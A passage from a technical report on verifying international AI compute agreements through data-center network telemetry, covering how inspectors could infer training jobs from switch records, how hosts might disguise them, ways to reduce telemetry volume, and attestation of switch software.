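| 20,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 s | 0.04 s | 94 Gb/s |
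| 200,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 s | 0.04 s | 10.5 Gb/s |

With the second setting, the chip sends about a ninth as much data per second but does 12% more computation, because it spends less time on exchanges. An inspector who used bytes to measure computation would wrongly conclude that computation had fallen. But the host cannot raise *T* without limit, because a model usually learns less per token when it processes very many tokens between updates.

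Chips can also do extra work that causes no network traffic. To save memory, they often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a host that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

If network records show how many chips took part and for how long, the inspector can still calculate an upper limit on the amount of computation by multiplying these figures by the chip's maximum speed. The limit will be well above the actual amount, since chips rarely run near their maximum, but it holds whatever value of *T* the host chose.

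### Finding jobs in network records

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete test of inferring jobs from network records. Some of the researchers work at Huawei Cloud, which rents GPUs to customers who keep the details of their training jobs private. The team wanted to diagnose slow jobs without asking for those details.

Their switches copy parts of packets to a server, which produces a record of each flow with its addresses, start time, duration, size and the switches it crossed. LLMPrism processes these records as follows:

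1. It puts two GPUs in the same cluster if any flow connects them.
2. It merges clusters that occupy exactly the same servers. Tensor parallelism probably links such clusters, but its traffic stays inside the servers.
3. For each pair of GPUs, it uses the gaps between flows to separate one training step from the next.
4. It counts the different flow sizes within a step. If there is normally only one size, it labels the pair as pipeline parallelism, and otherwise as data parallelism.
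5. It corrects inconsistent labels. If A and B form a data-parallel pair, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well.
6. It treats the end of each burst of data-parallel traffic as the end of a step, which gives a timeline for every GPU.

From one minute of records, LLMPrism found 19 jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the teams running them helped confirm the result. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it labeled every pair correctly, compared with 96% without the corrections in step 5. For another job of the same size, LLMPrism's timeline was within 0.3% of measurements from inside the job.

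These results show how much an observer can learn without reading any payload. But Jiang and colleagues tested only training jobs, and their method assumes that every cluster it finds is a training job. It would also group the chips of a large chatbot service into a cluster, then analyze their traffic for training steps that do not exist. A single flow between two unrelated jobs would also join them into one cluster.

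SkeletonHunter, a system by Liu and colleagues, needs less data. It takes one throughput reading per second from each network card and groups cards whose traffic has a similar rhythm. Cards in the same group probably serve chips that do the same work in different copies of the model. If 512 cards fall into 64 groups of eight, there are eight copies with 64 chips each. The order of the traffic bursts then indicates each chip's place in the pipeline.

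SkeletonHunter uses these inferences to choose which connections to test for faults. Its published accuracy figures, such as 98.2% precision, measure how well it detects network failures, not how well it identifies the parallelism. It also uses Alibaba's knowledge of which GPUs belong to each job, which an inspector might not have. Liu and colleagues warn that the inferences may be wrong when customers are debugging or using a new form of parallelism.

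Port counters alone are much less informative. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that a single organization used to develop language models. Engineers there could not assign the switches' byte counts to individual jobs. The counts for one job included traffic from another job on six servers. A second job ran across two parts of the cluster, but counters were available for only one.

SAKURAONE's telemetry also took only one reading per minute, which smoothed out the bursts. In the 200,000-token example above, a one-minute average would show a steady 10.5 gigabits per second, or 1.3% of the link's capacity. One-second readings would show a peak about every three seconds, and 100-microsecond readings would show the link running at full speed during each peak.

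### What the Spectrum-X histograms show

The ring also explains why, when there is a straggler, the bandwidth histograms described earlier show healthy network cards either at full speed or idle. Each message depends on earlier ones, so one late chip makes all the others wait at the end of every message. In the example with 1,024 participants, each piece is about 2 megabytes and takes 20 microseconds to send. Khashab and colleagues describe messages of similar size in real collectives. The histogram does not identify the cause of the delay, but the engineers cared more about finding a straggler quickly than about diagnosing it.

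An inspector could use the same two-peaked pattern as evidence that a group of chips is working on one closely coordinated task. It would be weaker evidence of training, because serving a model to users across many servers also relies on collectives.

*FlowPulse* (2025) uses another regularity. During a training job, each switch repeatedly forwards nearly the same traffic, so a small deviation can indicate a fault. In preliminary tests on a network with 32 leaf switches, the method found a single link corrupting 1.5% of its traffic. An inspector might similarly notice a change in a declared job's traffic and ask the host to explain it.

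### Where the 95% figure comes from

Ansari's figure of 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, mentioned earlier as a result for signals that include network bandwidth, does not hold up when traced to its origin. Ansari took it from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which instead describes the result as "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". That report in turn cites *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022).

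Weiss and colleagues used data from 3,430 deep-learning jobs on a supercomputer at MIT to test how well classifiers could identify the kind of model each job was running. The classifiers used seven GPU measurements: two of utilization, two of memory, two of temperature and one of power. The best were right at least 95% of the time.

The measurements did not include network traffic. All the labeled jobs were AI training jobs, according to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), which introduced the data. The classifiers were therefore not tested on distinguishing training from serving, or AI from other computing.

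The result may also be too favorable. Many jobs used several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues treated each GPU's data as a separate example. They do not describe any step to keep examples from the same job together in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier could have been tested on jobs that were also in its training data.

The 95% figure is therefore no evidence that network telemetry can detect training. LLMPrism's results are much more relevant, although they do not include serving either.

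### Tests against an uncooperative operator

None of these network studies included an operator trying to hide something. At Huawei and Alibaba, the operator took the measurements, and the customers had no reason to disguise their jobs.

Researchers have run such tests with other signals. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into GPUs and identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised or unfamiliar workloads. They assumed the operator could not falsify the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single GPU. They reached 97% accuracy on ordinary workloads and then tried four ways of disguising training as serving.

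Kimpson and colleagues show that other activities can easily resemble training in power data. Five kinds of non-training load all scored as training, including a chatbot service whose requests arrived in regular waves. Two of the three classifiers gave lower scores to real training in which the chips did not work in step.

A host could cause the same confusion in network data by sending random numbers whenever the links are idle, which would hide the rhythm of training. In the 200,000-token example, the links are idle almost 99% of the time. Filling that time would use some power but might hardly slow the training. However, it would produce heavy, constant traffic among 1,024 chips, which would not fit a declaration that they were serving a chatbot in small, separate groups. The rhythm of the traffic is therefore easier to disguise than the number of chips that exchange large amounts of data.

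Scher and Thiergart also expect that a host could fool a classifier that relies on general signals such as power or network activity. They propose an initial period when the inspector can read the code and confirm that the host is running its usual, permitted workloads. The inspector records the signals from these workloads and later checks for departures from them. Detecting departures is easier than recognizing every possible kind of training, but the host has to grant access to its code again whenever its workloads change substantially.

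### Training inside one pod

The largest gap in the records is traffic on the scale-up network. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 9,216 chips per pod, each with a peak of 4,614 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, or half that in 16-bit. At an average of 40% of peak, one pod can perform 10²⁵ operations in about a week in 8-bit arithmetic or two weeks in 16-bit. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 68 days in 8-bit or 136 days in 16-bit.

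Newer pods are faster. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists a peak of 121 exaflops, or 1.21 × 10²⁰ operations per second, for a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips. At 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 24 days, if it could use the same number format as the peak figure.

During such a run, scale-out switches might record only data being loaded and copies being saved, and even this traffic could use a separate storage network. The largest training runs would still be visible, because they need many pods. Google Cloud says more than a million TPU 8t chips can train as one cluster. This gap could be acceptable in an agreement that limited only runs of that size, but not in one with a limit near 10²⁵ operations.

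The gap is growing in NVIDIA's systems too. They now join 72 GPUs with copper links in one rack, and Cankaya expects a version with 576. As these groups grow, tensor parallelism and other heavy exchanges can stay inside them.

### Encrypted headers

Encrypting only the payload makes little difference, because the methods described above do not read it. *FLINT* (2026) cites an earlier system that used packet statistics from encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to distinguish two broad types of neural network. It also reports that coarse communication statistics were not enough to distinguish modern model families.

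Encrypting the headers matters more, and the effect depends on where the encryption starts and ends. If the network cards encrypt everything except the outer addresses, a switch can still count the bytes between two cards, but it can no longer read the RoCE connection and sequence numbers, which the collector would use to match reports about the same packet. If the host sends traffic through shared gateways, the switch may be able to read only the gateways' addresses.

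Some networks instead encrypt each link separately, and every switch decrypts each packet to read its headers. An optical tap on the fiber would then record unreadable data, but encryption wouldn't affect the switch's telemetry. Cankaya expects encrypted chip-to-chip networks to become more common as NVIDIA extends its security features, which may make switch telemetry more useful relative to taps.

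### Training with little communication

Groups of chips can also train separately for many steps and only occasionally combine their results. Suppose 16 groups of 256 GPUs each hold a model with 70 billion parameters. The gradients take up 140 gigabytes, so in a ring all-reduce each group sends about 262 gigabytes. The traffic depends on how often the groups do this, here with steps of five seconds:

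| Exchange between groups | Average traffic sent by each group |
|---|---|
| Every step | 420 Gb/s |
| Every 500 steps | 0.84 Gb/s |

The lower figure is almost the same as the 0.8 gigabits per second that Cankaya estimates for 256 GPUs serving a chatbot. A bandwidth limit that allows the chatbot would therefore also allow this kind of training. The resulting model's performance depends on the training method.

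An inspector could still use addresses to tell the two cases apart, because a chatbot's answers go to users outside the building, while gradients go to other groups of chips. With records of traffic between each pair of cards, the inspector would notice 16 groups exchanging equal amounts of data every 42 minutes. If the groups were in different buildings, the inspector would need to combine records from every building.

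### Serving and reinforcement learning

Scher and Thiergart's proposal for slow links relies on the fact that separate groups of chips exchange little data when they serve a model. They estimate that an efficient serving group has dozens to a few hundred chips. Within each group, however, serving traffic can look like training traffic. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, serves its models with 4-server units that read users' requests and 18-server units that write the answers. With eight GPUs per server, a writing unit has 144 GPUs. These GPUs may exchange activations synchronously for each token, as they would in training with expert parallelism. The reading units also send large blocks of intermediate results to the writing units.

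Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines training and inference. Many chips generate answers with the current model, much as a chatbot service would. A program scores the answers, and another set of chips uses the scores to adjust the weights. The generating chips then receive the new weights and begin again.

Most of the chips in such a job could appear to be serving users, even though their work contributes to training. One possible sign of training is the regular delivery of new weights. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each group of generating chips would receive about 140 gigabytes after every update, perhaps every few minutes. A chatbot service would normally need new weights only when the company released a new version or started more copies.

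Where the answers go is another clue, because in reinforcement learning they would go to the chips that do the training and not to outside users. But many companies also use models internally, with other programs reading the answers. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their methods on reinforcement learning, so their results don't give an error rate for it.

### What path, delay and queue data add

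The studies that inferred jobs relied almost entirely on addresses, byte counts and times. SkeletonHunter inferred the parallelism from each card's throughput alone. LLMPrism's records included the switches on each flow's route, but it used this route data to find congested switches, not to identify jobs.

An inspector can learn little about the type of computation from a packet's path, particularly when the network sprays one transfer over hundreds of routes. The path is more useful for checking coverage. The inspector would want an explanation if a packet crossed a switch that the inspector does not monitor, or left through a port missing from the host's map.

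Delays and queues depend on the whole network as well as on the job. Khashab and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on conventional Ethernet and found that other traffic lengthened each training step from 735 milliseconds to 1.18 seconds. On Spectrum-X, a step took 667 milliseconds alone and 668 milliseconds with the other traffic. An inspector who knew a job's typical delays on one network could not expect the same delays on another.

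Queue data can help explain why training steps have become longer. If the queues have grown too, congestion is a likely cause. If the queues have stayed short, the chips may be doing more work between exchanges, and the inspector could ask the host about it.

Byte counts for each pair of network cards, taken at least once a second at the server-facing ports, would probably provide most of the network information useful for classifying computations. The small monitoring program described earlier instead counts bytes between groups of cards. Those counts could show that two supposedly separate jobs were exchanging gradients, but not which form of parallelism the chips used within a group.

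## How much telemetry would a large cluster produce, and how can it be reduced?

A network card that sends 4,096-byte packets at 800 gigabits per second sends about 24 million of them each second, so 100,000 cards send about 2.4 trillion. Suppose each packet crosses three switches, and each switch records its node, ports, hop latency and queue, which takes 16 bytes. The measurements then come to

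2.44 × 10¹² × 3 × 16 bytes ≈ 117 terabytes per second,

or about 10 exabytes a day.

This figure is an upper bound for full-sized packets in a two-tier network, because it assumes that every card always sends at full speed and that every packet goes through a leaf, a spine and another leaf. Cards often sit idle while the chips calculate. The training job with 20,000 tokens between exchanges used only about an eighth of its links' capacity on average. However, packets of 1,024 bytes would quadruple the figure, and a third tier of switches would add two more records to many packets.

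### Headers and processing

Measurements are only a small part of a telemetry report. In an example from *Telemetry Report Format Specification*, three switches record their node IDs and queue occupancy. The report is 104 bytes long, of which 24 are measurements. Most of the rest is report headers, INT headers and a copy of the packet's headers. The Ethernet, IP and UDP headers that carry the report to the collector add another 42 bytes.

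With INT-XD, every switch sends its own report. For a RoCE packet, each report would need about 114 bytes:

- 50 bytes to address and number the report, including the node
- 12 bytes of further report headers
- 12 bytes for the ports, hop latency and queue
- 40 bytes copied from the packet's headers

Three reports per packet would bring the total to about 835 terabytes per second, more than 8% of the traffic they describe. A switch may combine several reports in one packet so that they share the first 50 bytes, but the total would still be about 470 terabytes per second.

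The data would also be hard for the collector to process. *PINT* (Ben Basat, Antichi and colleagues, 2020) assumes that one processor core can handle 10 gigabits of tracing data per second. At that rate, the 117 terabytes of measurements per second alone would need about 94,000 cores, almost one for each network card.

### Sampling packets or flows

The simplest way to reduce telemetry is to report on fewer packets. If the switches sampled one packet in 100,000, their reports would total about 8.4 gigabytes per second, including headers.

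An inspector can estimate total traffic by scaling up from a sample. With *k* sampled packets of equal size, the typical error is about 1/√*k*. A card that averages 94 gigabits per second would yield about 1,700 samples a minute, for an error of 2.4%. Estimates are less accurate for short events because they yield fewer samples. A 4-gigabyte gradient exchange would yield only about ten, and a 100-megabyte transfer would yield none 78% of the time.

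The switches could instead sample flows, reporting every packet of only a few connections. This preserves the timing of traffic on those connections but not the pattern of communication among cards. An inspector who saw one flow in 100 could not trace a ring of 1,024 cards.

If the switches select packets by a calculation on header fields, a host that knows the calculation could run it before sending a packet and choose header values that keep undeclared traffic out of the sample. Adding a secret key to the calculation would help only if the host could not read the key from its own switch.

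### Choosing the sample afterwards

Nikolopoulos, Pappas and colleagues (2019), in *Retroactive Packet Sampling for Traffic Receipts*, worked on a similar problem. A monitor judges an internet provider by how quickly and reliably it delivers a sample of packets, so the provider has a reason to treat those packets better than the rest. In their solution, later traffic determines the sample:

1. The provider's equipment stores a short receipt for every packet, with a digest, a time and a flow.
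2. A hash function occasionally picks a packet as a "disclosure packet" for its flow.
3. The equipment combines each stored digest from that flow with the disclosure packet in another hash. The result determines whether it sends the receipt to the monitor.

In an older version of this method, the provider could hold packets briefly, learn which ones were in the sample, and send those by a better route. In experiments, this let it claim up to 41% less loss and delay than it had caused. Nikolopoulos and colleagues therefore exclude from the sample any packets that arrive shortly before a disclosure packet. To identify a sampled packet, the provider then has to hold it for longer than the better route would save.

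A treaty would need a further change because an AI host, unlike an internet provider, creates the packets it sends. It could calculate in advance which packets would become disclosure packets and which receipts those would select. The inspector would therefore have to supply a random number to choose the sample, but only after the traffic had passed and the switch had fixed its receipts. The host could then not predict the sample, even if it knew every detail of the method.

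Memory limits how long the switch can wait. The published algorithm needs a couple of megabytes for every 10 gigabits per second of capacity, or about 10 gigabytes for a 51.2-terabit switch. Much of that memory is needed because internet delays are long. Within a data center, an inspector's device might supply a new number every 100 microseconds. The switch would then hold about 156,000 receipts at a time, or 2.5 megabytes at 16 bytes each.

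### Reporting only changes

Many measurements barely change from one packet to the next. *DeltaINT* (Sheng, Huang and Lee) uses this to shorten INT data. For each flow, a switch stores the last value it wrote into a packet. When the next packet arrives, the switch writes the current value only if it differs from the stored one by more than a threshold. Otherwise, it writes a single zero bit.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the queue measures 10, 11 and 10 as three packets pass. The switch writes only the first value. It compares each new value with the last one it wrote, so a slow drift eventually triggers a new report too.

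The switch keeps the remembered values in a table of fixed size. If two flows map to the same entry, the newer flow's values overwrite the older flow's, and the switch must later send the older flow's values in full again. Collisions therefore use some extra bandwidth but do not make the telemetry less accurate.

In simulations with probe packets, DeltaINT cut the average INT data by 93%, from 112 bits per packet to 8.1. The reduction was this large partly because three of the four measurements, a device number and two port numbers, stayed constant on each probe's path. It would be much smaller for real traffic in a network with packet spraying, because a flow's output port changes from packet to packet. A variant of DeltaINT for tracing paths collects the switches' identities only from a flow's first packet, so with packet spraying it would miss nearly all the routes.

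*LINT*, by Chowdhury, Boutaba and François, reports a smaller saving, about 25% of the data in tests based on a university data center's traffic. The collector could still find more than 90% of the flows with high delays or a congested switch on their path. Each switch keeps one moving average of all its measurements and another of only those it has reported. The second average is also the collector's best guess for any missing value. When the two differ by more than a set fraction, the switch sends the current measurement.

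How much a host could gain from knowing the threshold depends on what the threshold applies to. With DeltaINT, the true value always stays within the threshold of the last reported one, so the host can hide only small differences. A rule that ignores flows below a certain size is much easier to exploit. If switches reported only pairs of cards that exchange more than 1 gigabit per second, a host could split 100 gigabits per second evenly among 128 pairs and trigger no reports.

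Training with little communication might not need this trick. In the earlier example with an exchange every 500 steps, each group's traffic would average about 3 megabits per second per card if it were spread evenly over time and across the group's 256 network cards.

### Spreading a measurement over many packets

PINT, the system that Ben Basat and colleagues developed, gives each packet a fixed amount of space, however many switches it crosses. On a route with three switches, it works as follows:

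1. The first switch writes its value into the packet.
2. The second switch replaces that value with its own in half of the packets.
3. The third switch replaces whatever it finds in a third of the packets.

With three switches on the route, each switch's value reaches the end in a third of the packets. To determine whether to write its value, each switch applies a shared hash function to the packet's identity and the switch's position on the route, rather than drawing a random number. The collector repeats the calculation to find out which switch wrote the value. On average, it takes 5.5 packets to receive a value from every switch.

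To save more space, a switch can write a short hash of its identification number. The collector compares the hashes from several packets with a list of all the switches until only one switch matches. Some packets can carry a combination of several switches' values, and the collector can calculate a missing value if it has the others. With two 8-bit hashes per packet, PINT traced a route through 59 switches from an average of 42 packets, while older methods needed at least 1,000.

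PINT can trace paths, estimate delays and control congestion at the same time with 16 bits per packet. For the cluster of 100,000 cards, this would reduce the measurements from 117 to 4.9 terabytes per second. The collector would still have to match each value to its packet, so headers would make up most of the data.

The collector can no longer reconstruct what happened to a single packet. Ben Basat and colleagues also warn that PINT does not work for very short flows and has difficulty when a flow uses several routes. In an MRC network, the collector could avoid the second problem by treating each group of packets with the same entropy value as a separate flow, but adaptive routing leaves no such label in the packet.

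A host that has the hash function can also compute which packets will carry the spine switch's value. If the host chooses the routes, as with MRC, it could send those packets through the declared spine switch and the others through a different one, so that PINT would show only the declared route.

### Probe packets

With probes, the amount of telemetry depends on the size of the network, not its traffic. In the two-tier design with eight planes and 131,072 cards, about a million links join leaf and spine switches. A probe from one leaf to another covers two of these links, each in one direction. Probing every link in both directions 100 times a second would produce about 5 gigabytes of measurements per second.

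But probes reveal little about the computation. They can show that a queue is full, but not whose packets are in it. Chowdhury and colleagues add that networks often treat probes differently from ordinary traffic. A host that can recognize the probes could give them priority or send them along a clean path.

### Counting inside the switch

A switch can also add up the traffic itself and send only the totals, as the small monitoring program described earlier does. The leaf switch is the best place to do this, and the memory it needs depends on how finely it divides the destinations.

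In the two-tier design, a leaf switch has 256 ports for cards, and the network has 131,072 possible destinations. An 8-byte counter for every combination would take

256 × 131,072 × 8 bytes ≈ 268 megabytes.

According to Sheng and colleagues, ordinary switches have only 10 to 20 megabytes of fast on-chip memory. On the Tofino chip they measured, 304 kilobytes made up 1.98% of this memory, which implies a total of about 15 megabytes. These figures date from 2021, so an inspector would have to ask the vendor about newer chips.

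Counting by destination leaf switch solves the problem. There are only 512 leaf switches per plane, so the counters take

256 × 512 × 8 bytes ≈ 1 megabyte,

about 7% of the memory on that Tofino chip.

These totals leave some uncertainty about which card received the data. If two cards under leaf 12 each send 4 gigabytes to leaf 27, the totals do not show which card under leaf 27 received which 4 gigabytes. Leaf 27 could also count the data it delivers to each of its cards, but if two pairs of cards had equal traffic, the inspector still could not tell which sender went with which receiver. Two jobs that share the same leaf switches could therefore look like one larger job, and the inspector would have to ask the host for more detailed records.

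Another way to save memory is a sketch, a structure of fixed size that stores approximate counts. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) describes sketches as a way to measure traffic without keeping a record for every flow. A common type, the count-min sketch, has several rows of counters, and each row has a hash function that assigns every pair of cards to one counter. When a packet passes between two cards, the switch adds its length to that pair's counter in every row. Different pairs may share a counter, which can make its total too high for a given pair but never too low, so the smallest of a pair's counters is the best estimate.

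AI traffic suits this method because each card sends data to few others. If 256 cards each send to nine destinations, as in the job that Liu and colleagues describe, only 2,304 pairs are active. A sketch with four rows of 65,536 counters would take 2 megabytes. The chance that a given pair shared its counter with other pairs in all four rows would be about one in 700,000, so nearly all the counts would be exact. Someone who controlled a host and knew the hash functions could create collisions on purpose, but these would only make the counts larger.

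Researchers have built smaller systems of this kind. *The Power of Indirection* (2026) describes a prototype with eight servers in which a Tofino switch collects traffic-matrix statistics in its data plane and the control plane reads them out. *Enhancements to P4TG* (2025) describes a traffic generator that keeps statistics in Tofino's registers. The generator limits how often the data plane sends timing measurements to the control plane, which could otherwise become overloaded. Reading totals periodically puts less load on the control plane, because the work does not increase with the number of packets.

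The whole cluster of 131,072 cards has 4,096 leaf switches. If each switch sent all its counters once a second, the total would be about 4.3 gigabytes per second. Most counters would not have changed, and the switches could leave those out. With ten active destination leaves per card and 12 bytes per entry, about 126 megabytes per second would remain. Unlike a minimum flow size, leaving out unchanged counters gives the host nothing to exploit, because even one additional byte triggers a report.

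Knowing the rest of the rule would not help the host much either. It could not hide traffic between two readings, because the counters are running totals. It could send data through a third card to hide the real destination, but that card would appear to be part of the job. The host's best option would be to keep traffic off the counted ports, for example by using the scale-up network.

### The least data for a treaty question

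The table compares the methods for a cluster of 100,000 to 131,072 cards. The last column assumes that the switch runs the agreed program correctly.

| Method | Data per second | Main loss | If the host knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT-XD on every packet | 835 TB | None | Nothing to avoid |
| One packet in 100,000, fixed rule | 8.4 GB | Short transfers | It can keep packets out of the sample |
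| One packet in 100,000, chosen afterwards | 8.4 GB | Short transfers | It cannot predict the sample |
| DeltaINT | Depends on how often values change | Small changes | It can hide changes below the threshold |
| PINT | 4.9 TB before headers | History of single packets | It can predict which switch's value a packet will carry |
| Probes | 5 GB before headers | The host's own traffic | It can favor the probes |
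| Changed counters by destination leaf | 0.13 GB | Exact receiving card, single packets | It has to avoid the counted ports |

Checking a limit on the traffic between groups of chips would need the least data. One counter for each direction of each group's link would be enough. With 128 groups, as in the earlier example of a small programmable switch, that makes 256 counters, which take up 2 kilobytes.

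To find out how many chips worked together, the inspector would need the counters for each destination leaf switch. Reading these counters once a minute would reduce their data to at most a few megabytes per second. Distinguishing training from serving would still require readings at least once a second.

The collector could arrange these totals in a traffic matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each destination. *Analyzing 10 Petabit/s Network Data with Accelerated Associative (Token) Arrays* (Kepner, Jananthan and colleagues, 2026) lists quantities that can be computed directly from such a matrix, including the total each source sent and the number of destinations it sent to (its fan-out). These quantities stay the same if consistent pseudonyms replace the real addresses, so an inspector could count the members of a job without knowing which cards they were.

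Kepner and colleagues used hundreds of GPU servers to analyze matrices at a rate equivalent to about a trillion packets per second, but the test did not include capturing the packets or building the matrices. The cluster of 100,000 cards could send more than twice that many packets per second. If the leaf switches did the counting, the collector would have to process only about 10 million entries per second.

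## How could an inspector know that the agreed program is running on the host's switch?

Byte counters on the leaf switches give a host few ways to cheat, but only if the switches run the agreed program correctly. INT includes no way to check this because *In-band Network Telemetry (INT) Dataplane Specification* treats every participating device as a trusted part of a network run by one administrator, who under a treaty would be the party under inspection.

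People have secretly altered network equipment before. *A Case for Remote Attestation in Programmable Dataplanes* (Sultana, Shands and Yegneswaran, 2023) recalls the "Athens Affair", in which someone patched programmable network equipment in Greece to switch on its wiretapping functions. The intruders could listen to the prime minister and at least 100 other senior officials. The operation was discovered only by accident, when an upgrade caused a malfunction. A host would have far better access to its own switches than those intruders had to the Greek equipment.

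### The layers inside a switch

The small monitoring program described earlier adds each packet's length to the total for its pair of groups. The table lists what those totals depend on, from the source code down to the hardware.

| Layer | What it does | What could make the totals wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Defines what the chip counts | A mistake, or an exception that reviewers overlook |
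| Compiler | Turns the source into settings for the chip | A translation that changes what the program does |
| Loaded configuration | Runs on the chip | The host has loaded another program or an old version |
| Table entries | Assign cards to groups | A card is in the wrong group |
| Switch operating system | Reads the totals and sends them | It changes or withholds some of them |
| Drivers | Carry data between the operating system and the chip | They return numbers that the chip did not produce |
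| Firmware | Starts the switch's components | It starts an altered operating system |
| Chip | Forwards and counts the packets | A design flaw or hidden function leaves packets out |
| Supply chain | Designs, makes and delivers the parts | Someone alters or swaps a part on the way |

The host can change a table entry or load a program as part of its normal work. Altering the chip would be much harder and would probably require the manufacturer's help. If a government and its companies act together, as Cankaya assumes, a host might get that help from a manufacturer in its own country.

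A fault in a lower layer can defeat a check on a higher one. For example, an inspector may read the switch's table entries and find them all correct, but the readings come through the drivers and are unreliable if the host has altered those drivers. Harack and colleagues think that reliable digital verification typically requires looking at the whole stack.

### Proving that the program counts correctly

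Testing shows how a program handles the packets that someone chose to send, while a formal proof covers every possible packet because it derives the program's behavior from the rules of the programming language.

Most earlier tools for P4 checked only the match-action stages. Wang, Pan and Appel (2024), in *Comprehensive Verification of Packet Processing*, also cover the parser, the deparser and parts of the switch that P4 can configure but not program, such as the unit that duplicates packets. One of the two programs they verified for Tofino is close to what an inspector might want. It sends selected header fields from every 1,024th packet to a monitoring channel:

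1. A counter goes up by one for each packet. At every 1,024th, the program adds a header with the sampled fields and requests a duplicate.
2. The duplication unit, which is not written in P4, makes the copy.
3. On the output side, the program removes the added header from the original and the ordinary headers from the copy.

The proof has to cover the duplication unit's settings as well as the P4 code, because with the wrong settings the monitoring channel would receive nothing even if the code were correct.

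Wang and colleagues also found a bug that no test on their switch could have revealed. The programmer had forgotten to give a field a starting value. The compiler set the field to zero, so the program worked, but the rules of P4 allow a later compiler to leave arbitrary data there. They found the bug only when they tried to prove the behavior of the whole switch.

A computer checks these proofs, so the host and the inspector could each repeat the check on their own machines, whoever wrote the proof. They would still have to agree that the proven statement is the one they need. For example, a Tofino typically has four copies of its pipeline, which share no memory, so a statement about "every 1,024th packet" would hold for each copy but not for the switch as a whole.

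The proof also assumes that the chip works as its documentation describes. Wang and colleagues translated Intel's documentation into mathematical models and assumed only minimal correct behavior for some components. An inspector would need similar documentation from Cisco or Broadcom to prove anything about a current AI switch.

Table entries require further assumptions. *Securing P4 Programs by Information Flow Control* (2025) describes a tool that checks where data can flow in a P4 program, given a "contract" for what each table does. In one example, ports 1 to 3 lead to an internal network and port 4 leads outside. The contract requires the table to mark packets from port 4 as external, and the tool verified the program in about six seconds. But if somebody moved the outside cable to port 3, the switch would treat external packets as internal, even though the contract and the proof would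 still hold.

For the monitoring program, the contract would be that each card's address maps to the group the host declared. The verified programming interface in *P4R-Type* (2023) can prevent control-plane software from writing badly formed table entries, but it cannot detect a well-formed entry that puts a card in the wrong group.

### Testing the compiler

A correct program can still count wrongly if the compiler mistranslates it. Ruffy, Wang and Sivaraman (2020), in *Gauntlet*, spent eight months looking for such errors with randomly generated P4 programs. They found 96 bugs, which the compilers' developers confirmed:

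| Where | Compiler crashes | Wrong translations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared open-source compiler | 33 | 26 |
| Part for a software switch | 4 | 1 |
| Part for Tofino | 25 | 7 |

Compiler mistranslations matter to an inspector because the resulting program runs and may look normal. In one example, the shared compiler deleted an instruction that set half of a header field, because it wrongly treated a later step as overwriting the whole field. Compiler crashes hardly matter, because they leave the host without a program to load.

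Ruffy and colleagues found wrong translations in the shared compiler by turning the program into a logical formula before and after each step. A solver then checked whether the two formulas were equivalent for all packets. They could not do this for the Tofino part, which was secret at the time, so they calculated what a program should do with certain packets, sent those packets through the compiled version and compared the results. Some test packets disappeared because of hardware rules that the language does not describe, and the team had to discard those tests.

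The seven wrong translations for Tofino were all still unfixed when the paper came out. Those findings are now old, and developers have since added Gauntlet to the routine tests of the shared compiler. Intel's release of the Tofino compiler in 2025 would also let researchers apply the stronger method to it. But Ruffy and colleagues deliberately left out functions specific to one type of chip. These include P4's counters and registers, which the monitoring program needs most, so Gauntlet's results give little evidence about whether the compiler translates them correctly.

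At least 16 of the 59 bugs in the shared compiler came from changes developers made during the study. A treaty should therefore specify the compiler version as well as the source code, and a new version would need new tests. The inspector could also test the compiled program. *Towards Runtime Verification of Programmable Switches* (2020) reports tests of eight P4 programs on a software switch and on Tofino. The tests revealed both mistakes in the programs and platform-dependent bugs.

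### Compiling the same program twice

Even a correct compiler does not help if the host compiles something other than the agreed source. To prevent this, both sides can compile the source and compare hashes of the results, as suggested earlier for Tofino. This requires a reproducible build, in which the same source, compiler version and settings always produce an identical file.

Developers often have to change a compiler before it will produce identical files from the same source, because it may write the date or a folder name into the output, or place tables on the chip in a random order. A matching hash shows that the file came from the agreed source and compiler, but not that the translation is correct, since a faulty compiler would give both sides the same faulty file.

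For a closed switch, the vendor would have to let both sides compile its code, or at least watch the vendor compile it. Arista's reluctance to share its P4 source with customers suggests that such access would be hard to negotiate. Without it, the inspector could confirm only that the host uses the file the vendor supplied.

### Secure boot and measured boot

The inspector now has a hash of the approved file and needs evidence that the switch uses that file. Two mechanisms help with this, and a switch can have both.

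With secure boot, the switch starts only software with a valid signature from an approved key. Rollback protection also checks the version number, so that nobody can reinstall an old version with a known flaw. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attacks.

With measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next piece before starting it. The switch stores the results in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own secret keys. Measured boot leaves a record of unapproved software but does not stop it from starting.

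Attestation lets an outsider read that record. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) describe the procedure for routers and switches in an IETF document, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. They work for Juniper, Cisco and the US National Security Agency, so a rival state inspecting the switch would presumably want its own experts to review the design.

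They aim to assure a network's administrator that a device started with authentic, unmodified software. They worry about malware that makes a device misreport its condition, but assume that the administrator wants the truth.

### One attestation exchange

Suppose an inspector wants to check leaf 12. Both sides have already compiled the software and agreed on a reference hash for each part. The exchange then works like this:

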